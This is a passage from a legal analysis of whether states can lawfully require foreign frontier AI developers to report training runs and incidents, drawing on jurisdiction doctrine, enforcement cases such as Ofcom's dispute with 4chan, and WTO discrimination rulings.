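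Using residents' data might also connect a foreign developer to a state. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview AI, an American company, £7.5 million for collecting UK residents' images from the web for a facial recognition database. In October 2025 a tribunal held that the regulator had jurisdiction, but by December Clearview had permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). If the ruling stands, a developer that trains on residents' personal data may owe duties in their country without selling anything there. However, those duties would cover personal data, not the model's ability to hack.

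**Protection of the state.** A state can regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that is directed against its security, such as spying. This would cover a group that trained a model to attack the country's power grid, but not a company that trained a general-purpose model for sale, even if the model turned out to be good at hacking. A threshold of 10^26 operations selects projects by size, and almost all projects of that size are commercial.

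### The airline emissions case

The most useful precedent for market conditions comes from aviation. From 2012, the EU extended its emissions trading scheme to every flight that arrived at or left an EU airport. Airlines had to report their emissions and surrender allowances (permits to emit) for the whole flight, including the parts over the high seas and other countries. American airlines and their trade association argued that the EU was regulating conduct outside its airspace. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) upheld the law in case C-366/10, reasoning as follows:

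1. The scheme does not apply to an aircraft merely because it flies over the high seas, a foreign country or even the EU.
2. An aircraft at an EU airport is fully subject to EU jurisdiction.
3. An airline comes under the scheme only if it chooses to run a commercial route to or from such an airport.
4. The EU may allow that business only on condition that airlines meet its environmental criteria, and may count the whole flight when it calculates what they owe.
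5. The EU can fully apply its environmental law at home even if some of the pollution reaching its territory began elsewhere.

If the model is compared to an aircraft, its training run corresponds to the part of the flight that took place abroad. A developer chooses to offer the model in Europe, as an airline chooses to fly there, so a report on how the model was trained resembles the airline's emissions report. A model that the developer uses only in its own offices resembles an aircraft that never lands in Europe. An airline that flew to Paris did not also have to surrender allowances for its flights between Chicago and Tokyo. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells one model in Europe could argue that it owes no reports on its others.

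The court looked only for manifest errors, because customary international law is less precise than a treaty. It therefore decided only that the EU's view of its own powers was not plainly wrong. Courts elsewhere need not follow the judgment, and many governments rejected the law despite it.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a chatbot, unlike an aircraft on the ground in Europe, can serve European customers from computers in Virginia. The court added that the EU's climate aims followed from international agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol. No equally specific agreement supports reporting duties for AI training.

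### Is a condition on market access territorial?

Regulators often compare such conditions to product safety law. An official at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said in City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* that companies may not sell unsafe toys to British children, wherever the companies are based, and that the digital world should be no different. On this view, the state regulates only the sale, and a foreign company that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell there.

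One objection to comparing AI training rules with toy inspections is that an inspector examines the toy itself, while a training rule governs how a model is made. A developer that needs access to a large market has to follow that market's training rule at home, and if several states with large markets set incompatible rules, it may have to train several models. The law scholar Joanne Scott introduced the term *territorial extension* for a state's use of a territorial link to regulate beyond its borders. The term is useful because it covers both the rule's territorial trigger and its consequences abroad.

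Copyright lawyers have already debated whether a state may regulate AI developers abroad. Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the copyright law of the place where a model is trained normally governs the training. The EU's AI Act, however, covers any model available in the Union. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of scholars welcome this "market entry requirement" because it stops developers from avoiding European copyright law by training elsewhere. Quintais disputes that European copyright rules govern training abroad, but accepts in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality, can a fix* (2025) that the Act in practice makes respect for copyright a condition of entering the EU market. In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov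 (2026) considers the legal basis for such conditions uncertain and advises Britain not to copy them.

A reporting duty is easier to defend than a copyright condition, because the developer can train the model however it likes as long as it describes what it did. The duty is harder to defend if the report becomes a request for permission, and harder still if the state requires information about models that its residents will never use.

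The EU already regulates AI somewhat beyond its own market. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* discusses AI systems used abroad whose output comes back into the Union, for instance when a European company hires a foreign contractor that uses AI. That output still gives the EU a real connection to the system, which may be missing when only the developer's own staff use a model.

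### Getting a foreign developer to comply

The Lotus rule on enforcement remains strict, so a regulator cannot search a data centre abroad unless the host state consents. It can demand documents by post or email and impose a penalty in its own state if they do not arrive, but the penalty matters only if the company has assets or business there.

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American internet forum, began when 4chan did not answer a request for information. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports another £520,000 in penalties in 2026 over age checks and other duties. 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington and lost in September 2026 because foreign government bodies are generally immune from such suits. But according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, the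 judge also noted that 4chan had no presence abroad, so Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could defend itself.

By October, companies had paid only two of the eleven fines that Ofcom had imposed under the same law since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Ofcom's chief executive told members of parliament that if foreign courts intervened, the regulator might have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this remark as an admission that Ofcom's jurisdiction ends at the border. But Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remark concerned only collecting fines. Ofcom also got part of what it wanted from the sites that blocked British visitors,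 since it no longer had to worry about their British users.

Frontier developers have more to lose than 4chan by ignoring a regulator. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the three companies, which have offices and large revenues in Britain, challenged Ofcom's demands for data in court instead of ignoring them. They lost because they could not show that the burden was disproportionate. A developer with a London office and thousands of British business customers would probably also go to court rather than ignore such demands.

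A local representative gives the regulator somewhere to send its demands, but an outside firm in that role may hold little of the developer's money and none of its models. The main threat against a developer without local assets is therefore exclusion from the market. According to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*, courts can order internet providers to block a site, and can also order its removal from search results or restrictions on its payments.

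These tools work poorly against downloadable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to other sites and run them on their own computers. Blocking the developer's website would not remove those copies, and a developer that earns nothing from local users would lose no revenue. It is also unclear whether such a developer has offered its model in every country where someone can download it. The state could ban local companies from using the model, but this would punish them for the developer's failure to report. It could also require them to report on their own use, but they would rarely know much about how the model was trained.

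### When two states give opposite orders

A developer's own government may forbid it from reporting abroad, even if it wants to. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law did not identify which authority gives the approval. According to Global Law Office (2021), legislators dropped an earlier condition that the foreign body must have asked for the data, so the ban also covers voluntary disclosure. Fines go up to RMB 5 million, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law a new milestone in data legislation* (2021).

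It is debatable whether an AI regulator counts as a law enforcement body, but one that can impose fines closely resembles one. If the EU's AI Office counts, a Chinese developer that received a demand from it would risk a Chinese fine for answering and a European fine for not answering. The European fine could be far larger, but a company whose offices and staff are in China is still unlikely to break Chinese law to comply with the EU's demand.

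Article 36 concerns data. A *blocking statute* goes further and forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. China issued rules of this kind in April 2026. According to Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire*, China's justice ministry can declare a foreign measure improper after considering factors such as the strength of the foreign state's connection to the conduct. The ministry can then order people not to comply, and those who disobey face fines, asset freezes and a place on a list of malicious entities. Under the same rules, China claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" to the country, so it objects to how far other states extend their laws rather than to extraterritorial rules as such.

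Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the ministry used these powers against an EU investigation in August 2026. It declared that the European Commission's investigation of a takeover by JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, was unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, and it prohibited anyone from complying. The ministry could issue the same order about a request for information on an AI model. Two bills before the US Congress, which Tsai also covers, would instead remove the immunity of foreign regulators that try to censor Americans and let the targets sue them in American courts. A developer might claim that a demand for a safety report is censorship, although it is not obviously so.

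Lawyers offer two doctrines for such conflicts. *Comity* is the restraint that courts show out of respect for other states' authority. *Reasonableness* requires a state with a valid basis for its rule to weigh its interest against those of the other states concerned. The 1987 Restatement treated reasonableness as binding international law, but the newer one treats it only as a guide to interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the practice to make it customary law, but argues that reasonableness can still bind states through general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention.

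Courts have given companies limited help. In the *Hartford Fire* case of 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers already regulated in Britain. It saw no issue of comity because American and British law did not conflict. The EU's Court of Justice was just as unsympathetic to foreign wood pulp producers in a 1988 case. A Chinese developer under a direct order not to report would have a better argument than the reinsurers, because it could not obey both states. If it only needed approval under Article 36, a court could fairly ask whether it had applied. A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by giving developers extra time while they wait for approval, or by accepting reports with certain details removed.

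### The example law

The example law has no such provisions, and its scope is too wide because it applies even to developers with no connection to the state.

The duty to report incidents is the easier of the two reporting duties to defend. If an incident does substantial harm in the state, the effects basis supports requiring a report, even from a developer with no customers there. Requiring a report of an incident in another country is harder to justify. If the model involved is on sale locally, the state could require a report as a condition of market access, since the same fault might harm local customers. If the model is not on sale there, the incident has little connection to the state.

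The legal case for the duty to report training runs depends almost entirely on market access. The reasoning in the airline case makes the duty defensible for models that the developer offers in the state, but the law covers all large runs, including those for models the developer will never release. The state could reply that internal models also cause incidents, as the Medicare agent did, and that a company's conduct with one model is evidence of how it will handle the next. This is a good reason to want the information, but the airline judgment does not extend to unreleased models.

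Requiring the report before a training run begins creates a further problem, because the developer may not yet know where it will sell the model. The legislature could require the report before the model's local release instead, which would make the duty easier to defend legally but give the government less warning. Or it could keep the early deadline but apply it only to developers that already have customers in the state.

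If the law covered only developers that offer services in the state and incidents that cause harm there, the government would lose few reports it could have obtained, because the law's only penalty has no effect on other developers.

The airline case is less helpful here because the court upheld a scheme that applied equally to European and foreign airlines, while this duty exempts domestic developers. The exemption also weakens any claim that the duty is reasonable, since a government that says it needs these reports for safety would have to explain why it does not require them from the developers it can most easily inspect.

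## How trade law decides whether an extra reporting duty is discrimination

WTO judges would decide whether the example law's exemption for domestic developers is discrimination by asking, in order, whether the agreement covers the duty, whether the foreign and domestic developers are "like", and whether the law treats the foreign ones less favourably. The complaining government has to prove its case on each question. The other state needs a defence, such as public order, only if the complaint succeeds on all three, and must then prove that defence.

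A panel, usually of three experts, hears each case first. The losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body until December 2019, when the body had too few members to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked appointments. Most of the law on discrimination comes from the Appellate Body's rulings.

### Whether the treaty covers the duty

The GATS applies to measures "affecting trade in services", a phrase that judges read broadly. It covers a duty to report training runs because a developer has to comply in order to sell, even though the duty does not regulate what a chatbot tells its users. If a developer sells nothing in the state and has no plans to do so, its home government would struggle to bring the duty under the GATS, because there is no actual or possible trade to affect. Trade law therefore gives the weakest protection to the developers with the best argument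 that a state has no power to regulate them.

Some of what AI developers sell is not clearly a service. The WTO's programme on electronic commerce had run for 25 years without settling how to classify digital products, according to IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers is easy to classify as a service, because the customer pays for work done elsewhere and receives no object. A robot with a model inside it is a good, though its updates may be a service. Model weights that a customer downloads and keeps are hard to classify.

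Whether a model counts as a good or a service affects what the state owes. National treatment under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, covers all products, whereas the GATS duty covers only the sectors a state has listed. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* therefore calls the classification a strategic choice. A government that has not listed computer services, for example, has a reason to call models services, because it is then free to favour its own developers. A complainant can still challenge the same rules under both agreements, as Russia did with the EU's rules on gas pipelines.

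Some researchers doubt that the old trade agreements suit AI. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* considers the existing rules inadequate for a technology that affects so many sectors at once. Soprana, in a thesis on AI and the GATS, found some uncertainty about whether rules from the early 1990s apply. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) rejects the claim that AI should be exempt from trade law, though it also argues that governments should regulate foreign AI and make it "locally responsible". The view that trade law applies is more convincing for reporting duties, since the GATS has no exclusion for new technologies and companies already sold computing over networks when governments negotiated it.

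Even if a model is a service, it may be unclear which service it is. Zhang explains in *Covered or not covered* that the GATS does not define services, and members may classify them as they like. Most use an informal list that negotiators drew up before the WTO existed. The WTO views AI development as a computer service at its core, which fits a general-purpose model that customers adapt to their own needs. But a state that never listed medical services among its commitments could argue that a model that reads X-rays supplies one. When the United States moved to bar downloads of TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China argued that American commitments on five kinds of service, from advertising to entertainment, covered the two apps.

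Even in a listed sector, a state may have made only limited commitments. The GATS distinguishes four modes of supply. The two that matter most for AI are supply across the border from computers abroad and supply through a local branch or subsidiary. For each mode, a state writes "None" in its schedule if it keeps no limits on national treatment, "Unbound" if it promises nothing, or the conditions it wants to keep. A state that has made commitments only for local subsidiaries could impose extra duties on a developer serving customers from California, but not on the same developer's local subsidiary.

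Article II of the GATS requires most-favoured-nation treatment in every service sector, including those in which a state has made no commitments. The exceptions are for trade agreements and for exemptions that states registered when they joined. A state with no commitments on computer services may favour its own developers over all foreign ones, but it may not single out developers from one foreign country for an extra reporting duty.

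### Whether two developers are alike

Both duties require comparing "like services and service suppliers". The leading ruling on this phrase is *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016). Argentina classed countries as "cooperative" if they exchanged tax information with it or were negotiating to do so, and as non-cooperative otherwise. The dispute concerned eight financial, tax, currency and registration measures, most of them aimed at services and suppliers from non-cooperative countries (Carlson 2016, *Argentina*).

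Several of these measures required extra information. A company from a non-cooperative country faced closer scrutiny when registering a branch in Buenos Aires and might have to produce more documents. An Argentine taxpayer who received money from such a country had to prove that it came from real business or from funds already declared. Panama, which had long been on the list, complained about the measures.

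The panel held that suppliers from the two groups of countries were like "by reason of origin". The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding. It explained that likeness is about whether services and their suppliers compete with each other, and that judges should look at both together. The evidence can include:

- the characteristics of the service and of the supplier;
- what customers use the service for;
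- which suppliers customers prefer, and why;
- how official classification lists describe the service.

Judges can also presume likeness if a law distinguishes exclusively by origin, because there will or could be suppliers that are identical except for where they come from. The panel in the Argentine case could not presume likeness on this basis. It had found that the difference in treatment was "due to" origin, but had also recognised that a country's place on the list depended on its arrangements for sharing tax information. USTR, the US government's trade office, argued similarly in the appeal that Argentina's decree set criteria about information exchange and applied them to territories and tax regimes as well as countries.

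Panama objected that governments always have some reason for treating foreigners differently, and that access to tax information was merely Argentina's reason for distinguishing by origin. If any reason could defeat the presumption, the presumption would have little effect. A reason that mattered only to the government would not have been enough, but the Appellate Body answered that Argentina had offered evidence that access to information affected customers' preferences, and therefore competition. The panel had to assess that evidence but had not.

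The Appellate Body did not decide whether the suppliers were alike. Without a surviving finding of likeness, there could be no finding of discrimination, so Panama lost even though no one had established that Argentina's measures were compatible with the GATS. Argentina's list of cooperative countries did not closely match its access to information. The law firm White & Case points out that Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative group after the dispute began, although the two countries had no information agreement and were not negotiating one.

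A difference in risk or oversight can make two AI developers unlike, but only if it affects competition between them. The Appellate Body took a similar approach to goods in 2001, when it treated the health risk of asbestos as relevant to likeness, partly because a danger of cancer is likely to influence buyers. A government might argue that a developer whose home state withholds safety information offers a different service from one whose home state shares it. The government would need evidence that customers agree, for instance that banks and hospitals avoid the first developer or that insurers charge its customers more. The popularity of Chinese models on the OpenRouter marketplace suggests that at least some customers disagree, since American rivals were available there too.

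Under this approach, a government can shape customers' preferences, for example by telling public hospitals to use only models that a friendly regulator has examined, and then cite those preferences as evidence that the developers are not "like". The Appellate Body acknowledged that domestic regulation can influence what customers prefer, but it did not explain how far a state may benefit from a difference it helped create.

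### What counts as less favourable treatment

Under Article XVII, treatment is less favourable if it "modifies the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic services or suppliers. A state may treat foreign suppliers differently as long as they are no worse off. For example, it could inspect domestic developers on site and ask foreign ones for written reports, if the two procedures were about equally burdensome.

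The clearest ruling on extra paperwork is the WTO Appellate Body's report in a dispute over cigarettes, *Thailand* (2011). It applied the GATT, but the test of less favourable treatment is essentially the same. According to the report, Thailand's only cigarette manufacturer was a state monopoly. Wholesalers and shops that resold its cigarettes were exempt from value added tax, and so from the related paperwork. Resellers of imported cigarettes had to file a monthly tax form, keep records of tax and stock, and report revenue and expenses, or face penalties. A shop that already filed the monthly form because it sold other taxable goods still did not have to include its domestic cigarettes.

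The Philippines, which exported cigarettes to Thailand, complained about the requirements. Thailand called them "very minor" and argued that the panel had found only a theoretical possibility of harm. The Appellate Body agreed that a difference in the rules does not automatically make treatment less favourable. But it said that when the sole difference is an extra requirement on imports, that difference is a "significant indication" that competitive conditions have changed to the imports' disadvantage.

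Judges normally also have to explain how the requirement affects competition. In this case, the paperwork cost money, and a reseller could avoid that cost by not stocking imports. A statistical study also indicated that smokers switched to some degree between domestic and imported brands, so small differences could affect competition.

The Philippines did not have to show that sales of imported cigarettes had fallen. Australia, a third party in the appeal, was concerned that the panel had asked only whether the rules might "potentially" affect competition, when earlier panels had required more. The Appellate Body required a genuine relationship between the rule and the loss of competitive opportunities, and declined to make the probability of harm the test. Judges can often infer that relationship from how the rule works. Thailand also argued that it needed the records to enforce its tax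 law, but that defence failed.

Thailand's reporting duties fell on local businesses, not on the foreign manufacturer, yet they still counted as discrimination against imports. A government therefore could not avoid discriminating against foreign AI models by placing the duty on local hospitals, if they had to report on the foreign models they use but not on domestic ones. Some hospitals would choose a domestic model to avoid the extra work.

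A separate ruling in the case concerned the consequences of not filing. The tax was 7% of a fixed retail price, and a reseller of imported cigarettes could normally reduce its bill to zero by claiming a credit for tax already paid. A reseller that failed to file the form or produce a valid invoice lost the credit and had to pay the tax. Resellers of domestic cigarettes could never owe it. The Appellate Body rejected Thailand's defence that any careful reseller could avoid the tax, holding that an element of private choice did not excuse the state. By the same reasoning, a foreign developer's ability to avoid exclusion by filing on time would not excuse the example law.

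A footnote to Article XVII provides that a state need not compensate for competitive disadvantages that result from a supplier's foreign character. For example, a Korean developer may have to translate its documents, hire a lawyer who knows the local rules and answer questions at night. If domestic developers have to file the same report, these extra burdens come from being foreign. The footnote does not excuse a report that only foreign developers have to file, because the law itself then causes the burden.

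The gas dispute, *EU–Energy Package*, concerned a security check. Under a 2009 EU directive, a company that operated a gas transmission pipeline needed a certificate from a national regulator. According to the WTO panel's report, *European Union and its Member States* (2018), the regulator had an additional duty when someone from outside the EU controlled the operator or the pipeline's owner. It had to assess whether certification would put energy supplies at risk, and refuse it unless the applicant showed that it would not. Companies under EU control generally did not face this assessment.

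Russia challenged the laws that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed to implement the foreign-control check. All three had listed pipeline transport in their schedules for suppliers with a local presence. The EU did not dispute that the check was less favourable to foreigners. The panel agreed that an additional condition for foreign suppliers modified competition in favour of domestic ones, even though regulators had so far granted every application.

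The EU argued that the check was necessary to maintain public order. The panel provisionally accepted this, because a foreign government could put pressure on a pipeline operator that its nationals controlled. But the defence failed because EU-controlled operators faced no comparable check, even though their owners might also have business interests abroad.

In its notice of appeal, the European Union (2018) contested only this last step, not the finding that the treatment was less favourable. The Appellate Body stopped functioning before it ruled, so the panel's report never became binding. The report is a weaker precedent than the cigarette ruling, both for that reason and because the EU conceded the point that matters most here. The concession is still informative, since the EU's lawyers evidently saw little chance of defending an extra check for foreigners as equal treatment.

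### Neutral rules with unequal effects

The best example of discrimination in effect is *US–COOL*, a case about American country-of-origin labelling rules. Shops had to label beef and pork with where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and companies along the supply chain had to keep records to support the labels. The rules treated all livestock alike and did not require anyone to keep foreign animals apart from American ones.

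But in practice, a meat processor that handled both American and imported animals had to separate them or keep track of each. As ASIL's *The WTO Ruling on U.S. Country of Origin Labeling ("COOL")* explains, imported animals were a small part of the market, so it was cheapest to buy only American ones. Canada and Mexico complained, and in June 2012 the Appellate Body upheld the finding of discrimination. Processors had made their own decisions, but the rules had given them an incentive to avoid imported animals.

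An AI rule could work in the same way. Suppose that every business had to keep separate records on the origin and training of each model it used. In a country where one local developer had most of the market, many businesses would save effort by using only its model. But in most countries foreign models dominate, and the same rule would push businesses to drop the small domestic supplier. Foreign developers would have grounds for complaint only in the first country.

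The labelling ruling applied a different treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers technical regulations on goods. Under this treaty, judges first ask whether a rule harms the competitive position of imports. If it does, they ask whether the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction", in which case the rule is not discriminatory.

The American labeling rules failed this test because they were not even-handed. According to a WTO summary of the case, the record-keeping and verification requirements placed a disproportionate burden on producers and processors. They had to collect much more information than reached consumers, and some meat, such as that served in restaurants, needed no label at all. The aim of informing consumers was legitimate, and the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the rules failed to achieve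 it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods* (2012). A regulator that demands detailed records from AI developers and never uses most of them would face a similar objection.

For services, judges do not take the second step. The panel in the Argentine case had tried a compromise. *Guest Post on Argentina* (2015) explains that the panel declined to copy the test from the TBT Agreement but still wanted to consider regulatory aspects that affect the conditions of competition. The panel concluded that three of Argentina's measures did not violate national treatment because they merely offset the unfair advantage that suppliers in non-cooperative countries gained because the tax authorities could not see their affairs.

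The Appellate Body rejected the argument that a good regulatory reason can stop a measure from counting as less favourable treatment. A measure counts if it shifts the conditions of competition against foreign suppliers. Regulatory reasons belong under the general exceptions, which the GATS and the GATT have and the TBT Agreement lacks. The GATS also lets states decide which sectors to open to national treatment. In the Appellate Body's view, reading a further excuse into the non-discrimination duty would upset the balance between trade commitments and the right to regulate.

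The panel had worried that the exceptions cover only a few aims, leaving a state with another good reason for a rule without a defence. The Appellate Body replied that a state can pursue any aim without needing an exception, provided that it does not discriminate. This is a good answer for a foreign-only duty, since a legislature can nearly always extend the duty to domestic firms. It is less satisfactory for a neutral rule that burdens foreign firms more, because the regulator may be unable to even out the effects and would then have a defence only if the exceptions cover its aim.

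Facts about regulation can still be relevant if they bear on competition. For example, if domestic developers already undergo costly inspections that foreign ones do not, judges could take this into account when deciding whether a reporting duty puts foreign developers at a disadvantage. It would not be enough for a government to argue that it finds foreign developers harder to supervise.

Proving discrimination in effect takes more evidence than proving it from the text of a law. The complainant has to compare all the relevant foreign suppliers with all the like domestic ones, and show from the rule's design, structure and expected operation that it disadvantages the foreign group. A few unfavourable decisions are not enough, as Russia found with another of its claims in the gas dispute. It accused the European Commission of a double standard for insisting on a security assessment for a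 pipeline linked to the Russian company Gazprom but not in other cases.

The facts did not support that claim. The Polish state, not Gazprom, owned the pipeline's operator, so the example did not involve a Russian supplier of the service. Two of the companies Russia compared the operator with had applied for their certificates before the foreign-control rule took effect. Russia also cited the rule's nickname, the "Gazprom clause", and a press release quoting a member of the European Parliament, but the panel did not accept these as proof of the EU's purpose. A government challenging an AI law would need better evidence than a legislator's remark about American technology companies.

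### Testing the example law

The example law fares badly, but not in every state.

1. **Coverage.** The duty affects trade in services when a developer sells access to its models in the state. National treatment applies only if the state has listed computer services for the mode of supply that the developer uses, without a condition that permits the exemption.
2. **Likeness.** The law distinguishes by the location of a developer's headquarters and by nothing else, so judges would probably presume that foreign and domestic developers are alike.
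3. **Less favourable treatment.** Foreign developers bear the cost of reporting and the risk of exclusion. Domestic ones above the same threshold bear neither.

The state's best argument on likeness is that headquarters and origin are not quite the same thing. Under the GATS, a local subsidiary counts as foreign if foreigners own more than half of it or control it, for example through the power to appoint most of its directors. The example law would exempt such a subsidiary if it were a developer based in the state, so the law would miss some foreign suppliers. But that exemption would not help the foreign suppliers the law does cover, and the location of a head office is so closely tied to origin that the argument would probably fail.

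A state that exempts domestic developers from a reporting duty could face a complaint even if it has no frontier developer of its own, though few governments would bother to bring one. The state might argue that its exemption benefits nobody, which is a stronger argument than it first appears because without competition there is nothing to protect. However, the presumption of likeness requires only that there could be a domestic developer identical to the foreign ones except for its origin. The exemption would also give an advantage to any local company planning to train a large model.

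The state could also argue that the burden is too small to matter. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to raise its prices because of a report, whereas paperwork might well lead a small shop to stop selling imported cigarettes. But neither the cigarette case nor the gas case sets a minimum burden, and the extra requirement would itself be a significant indication of discrimination. The threat of exclusion is a greater disadvantage to foreign developers than the paperwork. A customer choosing a model for several years may prefer a supplier that the government cannot exclude for missing a 15-day deadline.

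The outcome can change if one fact changes.

| Version of the law | National treatment, if computer services are listed | Most-favoured-nation treatment |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Breach likely | Breach unlikely |
| Domestic developers file the same reports | Breach only if the effects are unequal | Breach unlikely |
| Domestic developers have equally costly inspections instead | Arguable | Breach unlikely |
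| Only developers from one foreign country report | Breach likely for that country | Breach likely |
| Only developers from countries that withhold safety information report | Depends on likeness | Depends on likeness |

If domestic developers must also report, the only complaint left would be discrimination in effect, that the threshold catches foreign companies and spares smaller domestic ones that compete for the same customers. A complainant would have to show that these smaller companies are like the large ones and that the threshold disadvantages foreign developers as a group. The state could reply that small foreign developers are exempt too, so the burden depends on size. The complaint would be stronger if the legislature had set the threshold just above the largest domestic model, because judges can infer a lot from a rule's design.

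The law as written could also face a most-favoured-nation claim. If only American and Chinese companies train models above the threshold, their governments could complain that the law favours smaller rivals from, say, Canada, even if the regulating state has no commitments on computer services. They would again need evidence about competition and the design of the threshold.

**Inspections replace reports.** This version comes closest to the usual justification for a foreign-only duty, which is that the state can inspect its own companies. Trade law accepts different procedures if they leave foreign developers no worse off. But the state would have to carry out the inspections, because an unused power to inspect puts little burden on a domestic developer, while a foreign one has to file every report. The state would also have to compare the consequences of noncompliance. If a domestic company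 that obstructs an inspector pays a fine, while a foreign one that files late loses its customers, the treatment is unequal even if compliance costs the same.

A law that applied only to Chinese developers would treat them worse than both American and domestic ones, and China could complain under Article II whatever commitments the state had listed. Because the law's text would distinguish only by origin, China could rely on the presumption of likeness. It would not have to prove a pattern of unfair decisions, which Russia had tried to do. The state would need a defence, presumably based on security.

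**Only developers from uncooperative countries report.** A legislature could instead copy Argentina and require reports only from developers whose home governments do not share safety information. This distinction is not based exclusively on origin, so the complainant would probably have to show that the two groups of developers compete, which would not be difficult if customers readily switched between their models. The legislature would also need to apply its criterion consistently. If it excused developers from a friendly country that shared nothing, as Argentina excused countries that had only begun to negotiate, the distinction would look much more like one of origin.

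## Public-policy and security exceptions

A law that discriminates against foreign developers can still be lawful if a treaty exception covers it. The GATS has two sets of exceptions. Article XIV covers public-policy aims such as public order and health, and judges examine closely whether the state needed to discriminate. Article XIV *bis* covers essential security interests and leaves more to the state's judgement, but it applies only in a few listed circumstances. The example law would probably fail under Article XIV because it imposes no duties on domestic developers, and under Article XIV *bis* because the danger from AI models is not, by itself, one of the listed circumstances.

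### The two stages of Article XIV

A state that relies on Article XIV must first show that its measure is necessary for a listed aim. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* includes maintaining public order and protecting human life or health among these aims. The state must then satisfy the article's opening paragraph, or *chapeau*, which forbids applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

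A reporting duty could help protect life or public order. A model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers endangers life, and one that helps someone shut down a power grid endangers public order. A footnote to Article XIV of the GATS limits the public order exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The article also covers measures that help enforce other laws, including safety laws, but only if those laws comply with the GATS. A government therefore cannot justify a discriminatory reporting law on the ground that it is a safety law.

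Judges worked out the method in *US–Gambling* (2005). Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online betting industry, challenged three American federal laws that banned remote gambling, although the United States had listed gambling services in its schedule. The United States defended the ban as a protection against money laundering, fraud, and gambling by children and addicts. The WTO Appellate Body treated necessity as an objective question, which judges answer by weighing four things:

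1. how important the aim is;
2. how much the measure contributes to it;
3. how much the measure restricts trade;
4. whether the state could reasonably have used an alternative that complies with the treaty and gives the same level of protection.

An alternative does not count if it is merely theoretical, or if it would impose prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties on the state. The state does not have to find and rule out every possible alternative. It makes an initial case that the measure is necessary, and if the complainant then proposes an alternative, the state has to explain why that alternative would be inadequate.

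The American gambling laws passed the necessity test. The panel had faulted the United States for refusing to consult Antigua about other ways to deal with the risks. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the result of consultations is uncertain and so cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative.

The United States lost on a small point under the chapeau. It had argued that it banned remote betting by everyone, wherever they were based, but another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or other electronic means. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the act had this effect. It ruled against the United States because the United States had the burden of showing that its ban applied equally to domestic companies and had not done so. Antigua also complained that prosecutors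 had not pursued some American companies, but the evidence covered only five companies, too few to show discrimination.

The defence failed because of a possible exemption for one kind of bet, so a complete exemption for domestic developers would be much harder to defend. The American concerns in that case were also about remote supply, not foreign supply. A government that worries about developers it cannot inspect has a similar concern, but the location of a developer's headquarters is a poor indicator of how easily it can be inspected. A domestic company that trains its models in a data centre abroad may be harder to inspect than a foreign company that trains them locally, yet the example law requires a report only from the foreign one.

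### The petrol case

The closest precedent for the argument about inspection is *US–Gasoline* (1996). The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to stop petrol from causing more air pollution than it had in 1990, so it needed a baseline for how clean each company's petrol had been that year.

A domestic refiner, unlike a foreign one, could have an individual baseline based on its own petrol, and could estimate it in more than one way if its data were incomplete. An importer could use its own baseline only if it had actual data for the petrol it imported in 1990, which the agency did not expect importers to have. Otherwise, its petrol had to meet a statutory baseline, an average unrelated to the petrol it imported.

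An American refiner whose petrol was slightly dirtier than the average in 1990 could go on selling the same petrol, but a Venezuelan refiner whose petrol had been just as dirty would normally have to make it cleaner.

Venezuela and Brazil complained under the GATT, whose general exceptions have the same two stages as those in the GATS. The United States gave several reasons for not offering foreign refiners individual baselines:

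- its officials would have difficulty checking data at refineries abroad;
- they would also have difficulty enforcing the rules against foreign companies;
- petrol from different refineries is interchangeable and hard to trace, so an importer might name whichever refinery had the most convenient baseline.

The United States argued that, because of these problems, the same conditions did not prevail at home and abroad, so the difference in treatment was not arbitrary.

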